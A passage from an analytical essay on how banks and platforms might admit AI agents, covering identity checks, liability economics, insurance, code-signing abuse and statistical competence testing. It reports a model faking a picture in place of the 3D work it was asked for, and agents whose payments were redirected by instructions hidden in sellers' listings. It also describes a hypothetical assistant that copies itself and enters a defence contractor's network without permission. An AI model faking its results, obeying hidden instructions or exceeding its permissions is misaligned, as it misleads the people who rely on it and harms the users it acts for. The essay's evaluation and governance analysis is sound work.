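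A wider difficulty is that one key can stand for very many people. Cloudflare uses the term "intermediary" for a service where the provider runs the software but a different user starts each action. A shop may trust the provider without trusting everyone who uses it. If one user commits fraud, the shop can't use the signature to block that user alone, so it has to accept the fraud, block all of the provider's customers, or find another way to tell them apart. Cloudflare is experimenting with sending information about the user with the request. Giving every person a separate key would be simpler, but Meunier and Major warn against it because websites could then use the keys to track people.

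Sometimes the signature doesn't identify the company that built the agent. Many agents work through a browser that another company runs on its own servers, and Lee explains in *The age of agents* that the browser company may be the one that signs. The shop then knows whose browser it is dealing with, but not necessarily whose agent. Web Bot Auth allows the agent and the browser to sign the same request, which shows that both took part, but not that the agent's provider authorised the browser company to act for it.

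Much of what a platform can read about an agent comes from the agent's provider. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a standard file in which the provider states the agent's identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect from it. A shop could use this file to sort its visitors, and a false statement could later count against the provider. But somebody still has to compare the stated purpose with what the agent does, as Cloudflare's policy provides. A provider caught making a false statement can also abandon its address and start signing from a new one, which Web Bot Auth doesn't try to prevent. Returning to Visa's registry would be harder, because a new application needs a legal name and a business identifier.

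## What identity alone achieves

Even if a platform could always identify the company behind an agent, despite stolen keys and abandoned web addresses, it would not know how well the agent does its work. Supporters of identity checks alone think it doesn't need to. If people can find a provider, they can sue it and platforms can ban it, so the provider has its own reasons to build an agent that notices forged invoices. The provider is also better placed than the bank to do this, because it wrote the agent's instructions, chose the model and can read the logs of the agent's mistakes. A bank would have to test the agent without seeing how it works inside, and repeat the test whenever the provider changed the model.

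Identity checks may also bring agents more business. Chan and colleagues compare them to ridesharing, where passengers worry less about getting into a stranger's car because the company has verified the driver. The mill might deal more readily with an agent if it could find out whom to pursue when something went wrong. An intermediary could hold the name and release it only for legal action.

### Liability or a safety standard

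Economists have long studied a similar choice between making people pay for the accidents they cause and making them meet a safety standard beforehand. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors in this choice: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

For agents, knowledge and running costs mostly favour liability over a standard. The provider knows its agent best, and courts deal only with agents that have caused harm, whereas a bank that sets a test has to examine all of them. The case for a standard is that a small provider may be unable to pay for a large mistake, and victims may never learn whose software was involved.

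Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) expresses the injurer's choice as a formula. With slightly different notation, an agent provider chooses its level of care, x, to minimise

c(x) + p(x) · q · min(h, a)

Here c(x) is the cost of care, and p(x) is the chance that the agent causes harm, which falls as care increases. q is the chance that the provider has to pay, h is the size of the harm, and a is the provider's assets. If it has to pay, the provider pays the smaller of h and a, since it can't pay more than it has. Society bears the whole harm, so the best level of care for society minimises c(x) + p(x) · h.

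For example, suppose the same forged layout fools a start-up's agent in 24 customers' accounts, causing $100,000 in losses. The start-up has $20,000, and the victims have a 50% chance of tracing the payments to it and winning. Its expected payment is 0.5 × $20,000 = $10,000, or 10% of the losses. Perfect identification would raise that chance to 100% and the start-up's share to 20%. No identity check can make the start-up pay the other 80%, because it doesn't have the money.

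Whether this changes the start-up's behaviour depends on how much testing costs. Suppose that without testing it has a 10% chance each year of causing such a loss. Basic tests cost $600 and reduce the chance to 6%, while thorough tests cost $3,000 and reduce it to 2%. The table adds the cost of testing to the expected payment. The numbers are invented, and the last two rows assume that the start-up can pay for all the harm.

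| Chance of having to pay | Assets | No tests | Basic tests | Thorough tests | Cheapest for the start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20,000 | $1,000 | $1,200 | $3,200 | No tests |
| 100% | $20,000 | $2,000 | $1,800 | $3,400 | Basic tests |
| 50% | $100,000 | $5,000 | $3,600 | $4,000 | Basic tests |
| 100% | $100,000 | $10,000 | $6,600 | $5,000 | Thorough tests |

In the last row, the start-up bears the full cost of its mistakes, so the cheapest choice for the start-up is also the cheapest for society. Better identification leads it to run some tests, but it runs thorough ones only if victims can both find it and collect full compensation from it.

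Lawyers call someone who can't pay what they owe "judgment proof", and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, notes that firms can be in this position as well as individuals. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, compare injurers who can't pay with injurers whom nobody can find. Both expect to escape part of the cost, so both may take too little care. But a low chance of having to pay reduces the expected cost of every mistake by the same proportion, while a lack of assets removes only the cost above what the injurer can pay. A start-up with $20,000 loses no more from a $1 million mistake than from a $20,000 one, so it has little extra reason to prevent the worst losses.

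Identity checks therefore work best when losses are small compared with the provider's assets. The start-up could pay for the bakery's single $4,200 loss, and Meta could pay for many like it. Identity checks work less well when copies of a small provider's agent make the same mistake in many accounts at once.

Even perfect identification usually won't raise q to 1. Victims also have to notice the loss, show the agent caused it, and decide the money is worth a lawsuit. The provider's terms of service may try to rule out such claims. Where a bank's own terms make the customer bear the loss, the bank has little reason to pursue the provider.

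The formula also assumes that the provider pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. If the law makes only careless providers pay, a court still has to judge how well the provider built the agent, but only after a loss and only in cases that are brought.

### When a test does better

An admission test is a kind of safety standard. The regulator in Shavell's 1983 model can't see how much harm each party might do, so it sets one standard for everyone, suited to the average risk. Low-risk parties then spend too much on care and high-risk parties too little.

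In the same example, a second provider offers an agent that only reads account balances and could do at most $1,000 of harm. If tests cost the same as for the first agent and reduce the risk by the same proportions, this agent isn't worth testing. A bank that had to set one standard for both agents would do best to require basic tests. Tests and expected harm would then cost society a total of $7,260 a year.

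If victims had a 50% chance of making a provider pay, liability without required tests would cost $10,100, because neither provider would test its agent. With perfect identification it would cost $6,700, because the start-up whose agent makes payments would run basic tests. The other provider would sensibly run none. So in this example, better identification is enough to make liability cost less than a uniform test, even though the start-up still can't pay in full.

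But a bank doesn't have to treat the two agents alike, because it can see which one is asking to send money. If it required thorough tests only for payments, the cost would fall to $5,100, the lowest possible. So the argument that providers know more about the risk is weaker for platforms than for Shavell's regulator, provided the bank's tests reduce harm.

Shavell favours using both liability and standards in most cases. If injurers sometimes escape paying but liability is still a substantial threat, the best standard is lower than it would be without liability, and the riskiest parties take more care than it requires because somebody may sue them. Liability alone works best only if every injurer pays in full, and it adds nothing to a standard if injurers hardly ever pay. A standard can also correct for a danger that the parties underestimate. A bank that has seen thousands of forged invoices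 may understand that danger better than a new provider does. But Shavell's regulator wants to minimise the total cost to society, whereas a bank might also want to fail an agent for moving deposits elsewhere.

### Bonds and insurance

A platform can make up for a provider's lack of assets by asking for money in advance. The start-up could leave an $80,000 bond with the bank, which would use it to compensate any victims and otherwise return it. With its own $20,000, the start-up would have $100,000 at stake. But a company that has only $20,000 can't post such a bond, however good its agent is.

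Shavell (2005) considers two remedies for injurers with too little money to pay for the harm they cause: requiring them to hold a minimum amount of assets, and requiring them to buy liability insurance. A small provider can afford insurance more easily, since the provider pays a premium each year instead of finding the whole sum. Insurance also gives victims somebody who can pay them.

Whether insurance makes the agent safer depends on whether the insurer can verify how it was tested. In the example, the expected loss is $10,000 a year without tests and $2,000 with thorough ones. An insurer that could verify the tests could offer a discount of up to $8,000 for them, and the start-up would spend $3,000 on testing to get it. If the insurer couldn't tell who had tested, it would have to charge everyone the same premium, and a fully insured start-up would save money by not testing. So even if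 the platform doesn't judge the agent, the insurer has to if the premium is to reward care.

### Excluding a provider

A platform doesn't need a court to exclude a provider, and exclusion can hurt a company that has no assets to lose. If future business with the bank's customers is worth $80,000 to the start-up, the threat of losing it works much like an $80,000 bond. But the threat doesn't deter the start-up if it can return next week under another name.

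Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, model this problem as a long series of rounds in which strangers meet in random pairs and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1 point. If both cheat, neither gains anything. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. Players can look up everything that has happened under a name, but they can't see who is behind it.

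If nobody can change names, full cooperation can last. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rules in the last round, and they punish anyone who didn't. If new names are free, a player can cheat, collect 2 points, and then take a new name so that others cooperate with them again as a newcomer.

One way to prevent this is for established players to cheat newcomers at first, which newcomers put up with to earn a good name. Somebody who cheats an established player gains one extra point, but then has to start again as a newcomer and loses 1 point where they would otherwise have gained 1. This also harms honest newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick prove that if a few players are malicious or make occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement in a large group can sustain much more cooperation.

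For agents, the equivalent might be a low spending cap for any provider the bank hasn't dealt with before. Another of Friedman and Resnick's remedies is an entry fee, which lets players trust newcomers at once but keeps out people who would gain little from taking part. A large bond would have the same drawback.

They also propose a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An issuer gives each person a single certificate for a particular setting, such as a group of online forums. The certificate doesn't reveal the person's real name, but the person can never replace it, so a platform could exclude people without knowing who they are. Such identifiers would be harder to issue to agent providers, because one person can set up many companies and the issuer would have to recognise the same owner behind all of them.

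### Companies run by AI

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a more radical way to put an identifiable legal entity behind each agent. They distinguish between "thin" identity, which links an AI's actions to a responsible human, and "thick" identity, which picks out an AI actor with stable goals of its own. Banks and card networks are working on thin identity, but Arbel and colleagues think the law will need both.

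In one hypothetical case, someone lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because some part of this group has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Nobody recognises the agent named in the logs, and some of the others no longer exist. Thin identity would help investigators find out which human, if any, sent the agent that did it.

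But that human may have had no practical way to prevent the intrusion. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart for a murder by one of its employees but not the employee. In terms of Shavell's formula, more care by the provider may do little to reduce the chance of harm, in which case making the provider pay more would add little safety.

One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Its actions would count in law only if they carried its digital certificate, which an AI manager would control. The manager could give other AIs limited permissions, for instance to make certain payments. A bank that received an instruction from an A-corp could trace it to the human owners, and anyone the company harmed could claim against its own assets.

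Arbel and colleagues expect this to influence the AIs as well. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost anything, so the AIs managing an A-corp would have reason to avoid fines and to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. A-corps that did this badly would run out of money and disappear.

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning companies run by algorithms, on the grounds that they would mostly be useful for crime. LoPucki also thinks they might move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could make registration a condition of access to American markets or computing power. Another scholar, Maarten Herbosch, thinks agents consult humans too often for legal personhood to have much appeal. Arbel and colleagues say this is out of date, because agents can complete longer and longer tasks.

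The proposal also depends on AIs responding to legal penalties. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the penalties change. This is some evidence that they do, but a model may behave differently when it controls real money and could hide what it did.

A-corps could also make the problem of missing assets worse. If the start-up put its agent in an A-corp with only $1,000, victims could identify the company and still recover just 1% of a $100,000 loss. Under the proposal, the human owners could be responsible too, but only where they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Minimum assets or compulsory insurance would therefore matter even more than for ordinary providers. A platform would have to exclude the owner as well as the company, since the owner could otherwise register another A-corp.

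### Signed malware

Windows has long checked who publishes software, and criminals have found many ways around the check. To sign a Windows program, a publisher proves its identity to a certificate authority, a company that issues digital certificates. Windows can then show users the verified publisher's name instead of a warning. Like an agent's signature, the certificate doesn't show that the software is safe.

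*Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) started with more than a million signed malicious files and closely examined a small set of certificates. It found 72 that attackers had probably compromised, for example by stealing the publisher's private key. Eight publishers confirmed this, and five of them hadn't known. Certificate authorities had issued another 27 to criminals posing as legitimate companies. In all these cases, the signature pointed to an innocent firm. A market for such certificates also developed, and *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Gates and colleagues, 2018) investigated four of its leading sellers.

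The problem has continued. In *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found malware signed with 11,797 certificates from publicly trusted authorities. The authorities had revoked only 17.56% of these certificates, and 91,346 of the malicious files still passed Microsoft's signature check. Some abusers applied to authorities in countries with lax identity checks. Others obtained several certificates under the same name or slight variations of it so they could continue after losing one, an example of the cheap-pseudonym problem. Zhao and colleagues documented 315 cases of malware evading revocation this way.

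Among the ten largest certificate authorities, Zhao and colleagues found no significant relationship between the price of a certificate and how many certificates people abused. Ten companies are too few to show much, but the result doesn't support the idea that a modest fee keeps criminals out.

According to Kim and colleagues, publishers of adware, which bombards users with advertisements, typically sign it with certificates that authorities legitimately issued to them. Everyone can see who these publishers are, but that doesn't stop them as long as nobody sues or excludes them. An agent provider that steers customers towards services that pay it a fee might be equally willing to give its name.

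These studies probably make identity checks look worse than they are. They start from malicious files, so they can't show how many people the checks deterred from distributing malware. It should also be easier to exclude agents than signed programs. A signed program can keep running on a user's computer for years, and Kim and colleagues estimated that 80% of abused certificates remained a threat for more than 5.6 years after their first use on malware. An agent needs the bank to process every payment, so the bank can refuse the next one as soon as it learns of the problem.

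### Android's developer checks

Google is introducing identity checks for Android apps on a much larger scale. It had already verified most developers in its own store, Google Play, but Android users can also "sideload" apps, meaning install them from elsewhere. Since 30 September 2026, apps from participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand have had to come from verified developers, according to *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026). Google will start extending the rules worldwide in January 2027 with seven app distributors, including Samsung's Galaxy Store, and will gradually cover every source of apps on certified devices. Registered apps already account for over 99% of installs, according to *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026).

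Google's verification requirement is partly meant to stop banned developers from coming back under new names, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Google to require identity verification for all Android app developers*. This is the use of identity that Friedman and Resnick's model supports best. Google's main published evidence is less convincing. *Android developer verification*, a post on Google's Android Developers blog, cites an analysis that found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play. But Google Play also reviews apps, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to knowing the developer. The figure for installs isn't evidence of safety either, because much of the malware could be in the remaining 1%.

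The campaign group Keep Android Open objects that developers will have to pay Google a fee, accept its terms and provide government identification, even to share an app with friends. F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source apps, calls the rules an "existential threat". The requirements also burden honest developers, particularly those with good reasons to stay anonymous. Google has offered students and hobbyists early access to limited accounts, according to Android Developers.

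Users will still be able to install unverified apps, although Keep Android Open also claims that there will be no opt-out. According to Simons, users have to change a hidden setting, confirm that nobody is pressuring them, restart the phone and wait 24 hours. They can then allow such apps for a week or indefinitely. The delay gives someone on the phone with a scammer time to reconsider, and it doesn't depend on anyone knowing who wrote the app.

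It is too early to know whether the checks reduce malware. They started in only four countries, so researchers could compare infections there with infections elsewhere, before and after September. Researchers will have only about three months of data before the worldwide rollout begins, but Google is expanding the checks gradually, so they may be able to compare some countries for longer.

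## Testing competence before admission

Identity checks don't show whether an agent will pay a forged invoice. To test for this before admitting the agent, a platform must choose the task, the test cases, the number of runs and the pass mark, and then decide what an agent that passes is allowed to do.

### Building the test

"Paying invoices" is too vague to test. The bank in the bakery example would need to write down what a good agent does, such as paying each genuine invoice once and on time, and what the agent must never do, such as sending money to a supplier's new account number without asking the owner.

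An agent can finish a task and still break a rule along the way, so the bank has to score both. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores both on τ-bench, a set of tasks in which an agent handles customer service for an airline and can change bookings and issue refunds. The paper records whether the agent solved the customer's problem, and also whether it charged the wrong amount, changed a booking without permission, skipped an identity check or let the customer talk it into breaking the airline's policy.

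Good test cases are hard to find. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much paid freelance work AI agents can do. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers, collected 550 past projects from them, added some from elsewhere, and kept only 240 after several rounds of review. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work that a professional delivered. The researchers keep 230 of them private so that the answers don't leak into models' training data. A bank could similarly build a test from real invoices, with its customers' permission, and add forgeries like those it has caught.

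Even experts make mistakes when they write tests. An earlier audit of τ-bench found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, and Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. A provider that failed a bank's test because of such an error would be right to complain, so the bank needs a way to hear appeals.

The test cases should also vary in ways that shouldn't matter. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each instruction five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed the format of the data the agents received. Most agents handled broken tools and new formats well, but many did worse when only the wording changed. An agent that pays the mill when the owner writes "pay this" might therefore make a mistake when the owner writes "settle this".

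Payment tests are fairly easy to mark, because a program can compare the amount and account number with the right answer. Open-ended work is harder. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9% on the freelance projects, whereas human judges gave it 6.3%. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. That is good enough for comparing models, but an admission test has a fixed pass mark, and a judge this lenient would admit agents that people would fail. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that it was supposed to model in 3D, which a judge could only discover by opening the 3D file.

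The bank then has to decide what an agent may do once it passes. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the standard should rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be useful if a person checks its work, but not if it acts alone. Benson Wong of JPMorgan Private Bank similarly told Gordon that a wrong answer to a question is embarrassing, but a mistake in an automated workflow can have "vastly scaled impacts". So the bank could let an agent prepare payments after a modest test and require a much harder one before letting it send them.

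### Why one run isn't enough

A language model draws each word of its answer from a range of likely ones, so an agent may pay an invoice correctly once and wrongly the next time. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) consider this a central difficulty for payments in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Payment systems have to follow fixed rules that give the same result every time, and some payments cannot be reversed.

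Agents remain inconsistent even when developers turn the randomness down. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero wherever the provider allowed this and ran each task five times, but agents still often failed tasks they had solved on another run. Tiny rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers can change the outcome.

Davidovic and Tourpe propose separating the agent's judgement from the payment itself. In the first layer, the agent turns the owner's wishes into a structured request. A second layer approves or rejects the request under fixed rules, and a third moves the money without reinterpreting anything. They also recommend that regulators let companies test agents in supervised environments before full deployment.

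This design limits the damage an unpredictable agent can do, but competence still matters because, as with Visa's checks, an agent that misreads an invoice can make a request that satisfies every rule.

### Average success and success every time

Suppose two agents each pay 90% of the bank's test invoices correctly. The first always gets the same nine-tenths right and the same tenth wrong, perhaps because it can't read scanned documents. The second has a 90% chance on every invoice, whatever it looks like. The bank runs both agents five times on each invoice:

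| Share of invoices | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Right at least once in five attempts | 90% | 99.999% |
| Right on all five attempts | 90% | 59% |

Researchers call the second row pass@k and the third pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. Pass@k is useful for work that someone can check and redo, such as a mathematical proof, since one good attempt is enough. For payments, pass^k is more informative, because the bakery can't count on getting its money back and trying again.

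The bakery's owner would probably prefer the first agent, because the owner can learn to pay scanned invoices by hand but would have to check everything the second agent does. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with a consistency score, (2p − 1)², where p is an agent's success rate on one task, and average the score over all tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.64. But an agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so evaluators have to measure success as well.

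Small failure rates add up over many tasks. If an agent has a 99% chance of handling each invoice correctly, its chance of handling 100 invoices without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A business that pays 100 invoices a month would see a mistake in most months. At 99.9% per invoice, the chance of a month without mistakes is 90%, and at 99.99% it is 99%.

This calculation treats mistakes as independent, but the same forged layout may fool every copy of an agent. When mistakes cluster like this, error-free stretches are more common than the formula predicts, but bad days bring many more mistakes.

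### How many trials the bank needs

A clean test record is weaker evidence of competence than it looks. If an agent fails with probability p on each trial, its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So if an agent passes all n trials, a platform can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Trials with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
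|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the bank would need roughly 47,000 trials to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

If an invoice test costs ten cents to run, 30,000 trials cost $3,000, which a bank can easily afford. The Center for AI Safety's default budget for one freelance project is $50, and at that price the trials would cost up to $1.5 million. The need for a large number of different cases may be a bigger obstacle than money, because running one invoice 30,000 times shows only how the agent handles that invoice. The bank may also have to repeat the tests when the provider changes the model.

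The mix of test cases also matters. Suppose one in 1,000 of the invoices a bank's customers receive is forged, and an agent pays every forgery it sees. A random sample of 300 of these invoices has a 74% chance of containing no forgeries, so the agent would probably get a perfect score. The bank should test with a much higher share of forgeries than its customers receive and report the results for them separately.

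The pass mark involves another trade-off. Suppose the bank uses 300 cases and allows no failures. An agent that fails 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of passing, but an agent that fails 0.1% of the time would miss the pass mark about a quarter of the time. If the bank allowed one failure, the better agent would pass 96% of the time, but the worse agent would pass 20% of the time. The bank would need more trials to improve both figures.

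Retakes can undo much of this. Under the strict rule, an agent with a 1% failure rate has about a 63% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts, even if the bank uses fresh cases each time. The bank should therefore limit retakes of an unchanged agent or combine its results from all attempts.

### What happens to the good agents

Suppose 1,000 agents apply to the bank and 100 of them are unsafe, meaning the bank would refuse them if it knew how they would behave. The bank's test stops 80% of the unsafe agents but wrongly stops 10% of the safe ones.

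| | Admitted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe agents | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Unsafe agents | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

The test is useful because it reduces the share of unsafe agents among those admitted from 10% to 2.4%. But the bank rejects more safe agents than unsafe ones, so a provider whose agent fails can truthfully say that most agents that fail are safe.

The balance depends heavily on how many applicants are unsafe. If only 10 of the 1,000 were, the same test would stop 8 unsafe agents and 99 safe ones. Leaving aside the cost of running it, the test is worthwhile in the first case if keeping out an unsafe agent is worth at least 1.1 times as much as admitting a safe one. In the second case, it has to be worth more than 12 times as much.

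The bank may not weigh these losses fairly. If it admits an unsafe agent, it may face refunds, angry customers and bad press. If it rejects a safe one, most of the loss falls on the provider and on the owner, who goes back to paying invoices on Sunday. A bank that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to make the test too strict, and its interest in keeping idle deposits gives it another reason to do so.

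Suppose the bank gave the agents that failed a second test. If its errors were independent of the first test's, the bank would admit 81 of the 90 safe agents it had rejected and 16 of the 80 unsafe ones, raising the number of unsafe agents admitted from 20 to 36. If both tests used the same faulty marking key, the same safe agents would probably fail again.

The example also counts every agent equally. One unsafe agent with a million users could do more harm than the other 19 together, so it makes sense for a bank to test popular agents more thoroughly.

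### How reliable agents are now

Agents' skills are improving so fast that a test result can be out of date within months. When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects at least as well as the professional had. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best result, 15.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reported 41.3% for the new model, against about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A platform that had excluded agents in 2025 because of their scores would have had good reason to reconsider.

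However, at 41.3%, the best agent still falls short on most projects. Two other works suggest that a gap remains between benchmarks and ordinary jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and relatively self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that an agent could take over a whole profession. In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), six models attempted real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

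None of these scores measures how well an agent pays bills, so a bank shouldn't rely on them too heavily. The freelance projects include architecture, animation and jewellery design. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 scores 51.4% on a test of business workflows and 89.3% on one of general computer use. The bank also can't assume that an agent that does a long job well can be trusted with a short one. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on freelance projects that took humans longer. Agents could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some coding that would take a person hours. An admission test therefore has to use the task the agent will perform.

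Rabanser and colleagues' results are closer to the bank's problem. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. The models became considerably more accurate over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA, a test of general research and file handling. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can attempt a task in more ways.

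The results on rule-breaking were better. The most recent models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. But the most common violation for every model was making wrong charges and refunds, which would concern a bank.

These figures are not a reliable measure of today's agents, because stronger models have come out since and Rabanser and colleagues used only one software set-up for each set of tasks. The study is also too small to measure rare failures well. Five runs of 26 airline tasks make 130 trials, so even a perfect record would only put the failure rate below about 2.3%.

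### Agents in a simulated market

An agent may do well alone but badly in a market, where businesses compete for its money and some of them cheat. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft to study this. In the larger version, 100 agents shopped on behalf of customers and 300 sold on behalf of businesses. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one set of experiments and building contractors in another. A customer might want crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The shopping agent had to search for restaurants, ask them questions, compare their offers and pay.

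Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase as V × F − P. V is what a satisfied customer would gain in dollars, F is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise, and P is the price. If a customer required live music and the agent bought the right food from a restaurant without it, the customer lost the whole price. They ran each experiment five times.

When the search tool returned the three best matches, some agents brought customers' total gains close to the maximum possible. With a more realistic search tool, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced those gains by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

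The agents also strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, which a test with a single seller would never reveal. They chose it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever chose the third. Taking an early offer can be sensible if waiting has serious drawbacks, but a business facing such customers would gain more from answering quickly than from cutting its prices.

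In another experiment, businesses added fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or hidden instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost completely ignored these tactics. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much easier to fool, and hidden instructions often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. But Sonnet 4.5 was one of the two models that, in some conditions, took the first offer every time. It would have earned top marks on an admission test that covered only fraud, but its customers might still have overpaid.

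These models are now more than a year old, and later ones may compare offers better. The marketplace software is open source, so a shop or payment company could rerun the experiments with the agents applying today. The company would have more reason to worry about habits that change how all its sellers compete than about a single overpriced purchase.

### Putting test scores in credentials

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing each agent once and giving it a signed record of the result, so that it doesn't have to take the same tests at every platform.

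The agent applies to an issuer, which checks who created it and which tools it can use. The issuer then runs a standard benchmark suited to the agent's declared field and writes the benchmark's name and version, the agent's score and a link to the full report into a signed credential. In Xu and colleagues' example, an agent scores 0.785 out of 1 on a benchmark called AgentBench, with 0.82 for planning and 0.68 for using an operating system.

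When the agent contacts a platform, the platform checks that the credential's signature is genuine, that it trusts the issuer, and that the credential belongs to this agent and hasn't expired. The platform can also set a short live task, called a readiness probe. For example, the agent might have to summarise a text, look up today's date with one tool and process the text with another before a deadline. Passing shows that the agent is online and its tools work, but is little evidence of good judgement, since the same agent could still pay a forged invoice.

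A score of 0.785 wouldn't tell the bank much either. It doesn't show whether the agent fails the same fifth of the tasks every time or a different fifth on each run, nor whether its failures are spelling mistakes or lost money. For an admission decision, the credential would be more useful if it also gave:

- the number of different cases and runs
- the number of failures of each kind, with serious ones listed separately
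- the instructions and tools the agent had during the test
- the date of the test and the exact version of the agent

Xu and colleagues assume that the issuer is honest. Their security proof shows that an outsider can't forge a credential, but an issuer could still run an easy test or take a bribe to ignore a failure. The bank also has to know that the agent it is dealing with is still the one that took the test.

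### What app stores show

Since 2008, Apple has tested other companies' software before admitting it to the App Store. App Review covers every app and update, using automated checks and human reviewers. Its rules deal with safety, performance, business practices, design and the law, so Apple can reject an app for crashing, but also for offering too little or for breaking its payment rules.

Apple rejected about 1.9 million of the roughly 7.8 million app submissions it received in 2024, or about a quarter, according to its transparency report. The most common reason was performance, a category that includes crashes and unfinished apps. Apple later approved about 295,000 of the rejected submissions, which suggests that review also gives developers free, though slow, quality control.

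But these figures don't measure how accurate the review is. They give the total number of rejections, without separating the 80 from the 90 in the screening example, and they can't include the bad apps that got in. Some do get in. In February 2024, the password manager LastPass warned customers about an imitation called "LassPass" in the App Store.

Apple's fraud figures are also hard to interpret. The company said it stopped more than $2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions in 2024, but that total includes transactions stopped by payment checks, such as those that detect stolen cards, so it doesn't measure the effect of App Review alone. Apple also removed more than 146,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns that year, which is closer to an identity check than to a test of software.

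Apple applies a narrower version of its test in the European Union. Since March 2024, the Digital Markets Act has required Apple to let iPhone users there install apps from other marketplaces. Apple still examines these apps in a process it calls notarization, which also combines automated checks with human review. Notarization covers malware, serious crashes, misuse of personal data, threats to physical safety and whether the app is accurately described. It leaves out most of Apple's rules on content, quality and business models. Google's new developer checks on Android are narrower still, since they establish who wrote an app but don't review the app itself.

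People can easily mistake a narrow test for a broad one. In February 2025, the marketplace AltStore PAL advertised a pornography app as approved by Apple, because Apple had notarized it. Apple replied that it did not approve of the app. A bank that admitted agents after a basic test could face the same problem if a provider advertised its agent as "approved by your bank".

A narrow test can also lead to disputes. In July 2024, Epic Games said that Apple had twice refused to notarize its game store because some buttons and labels looked too much like Apple's own. Apple then approved the store, but the episode shows how a company can use even a safety check to delay a competitor.

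For agents, something like notarization seems a better starting point than full review. A bank could test for a few serious failures, such as paying an invoice twice, exceeding the owner's limits or obeying instructions hidden in an email. The owner would decide whether the agent was fast, cheap or clever enough. This fits the idea that the bank has a stronger claim to act where other people stand to lose. It also makes the statistics more manageable, because the bank can concentrate its test cases on a few kinds of failure. For each kind, 3,000 varied cases without a failure would support a claim that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 cases, though only for cases like those tested.

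## Testing alignment, and checking that the tested agent is the one that acts

Before testing an agent's alignment, a platform has to decide whose wishes the agent should follow, and its own interests can distort the answer.

### Whose wishes count

Suppose the bakery's agent searches an online shop for the dough mixer. The shop lists a sponsored mixer first, at $430, while another seller offers the same model for $380 on the second page. The shop may call an agent well behaved if it accepts the shop's ranking and pays attention to the advertisements, especially if the shop earns money from them, as Amazon does. The owner wants an agent that ignores both and finds the $380 mixer. If the shop writes the alignment test, an agent that serves the owner well could fail it.

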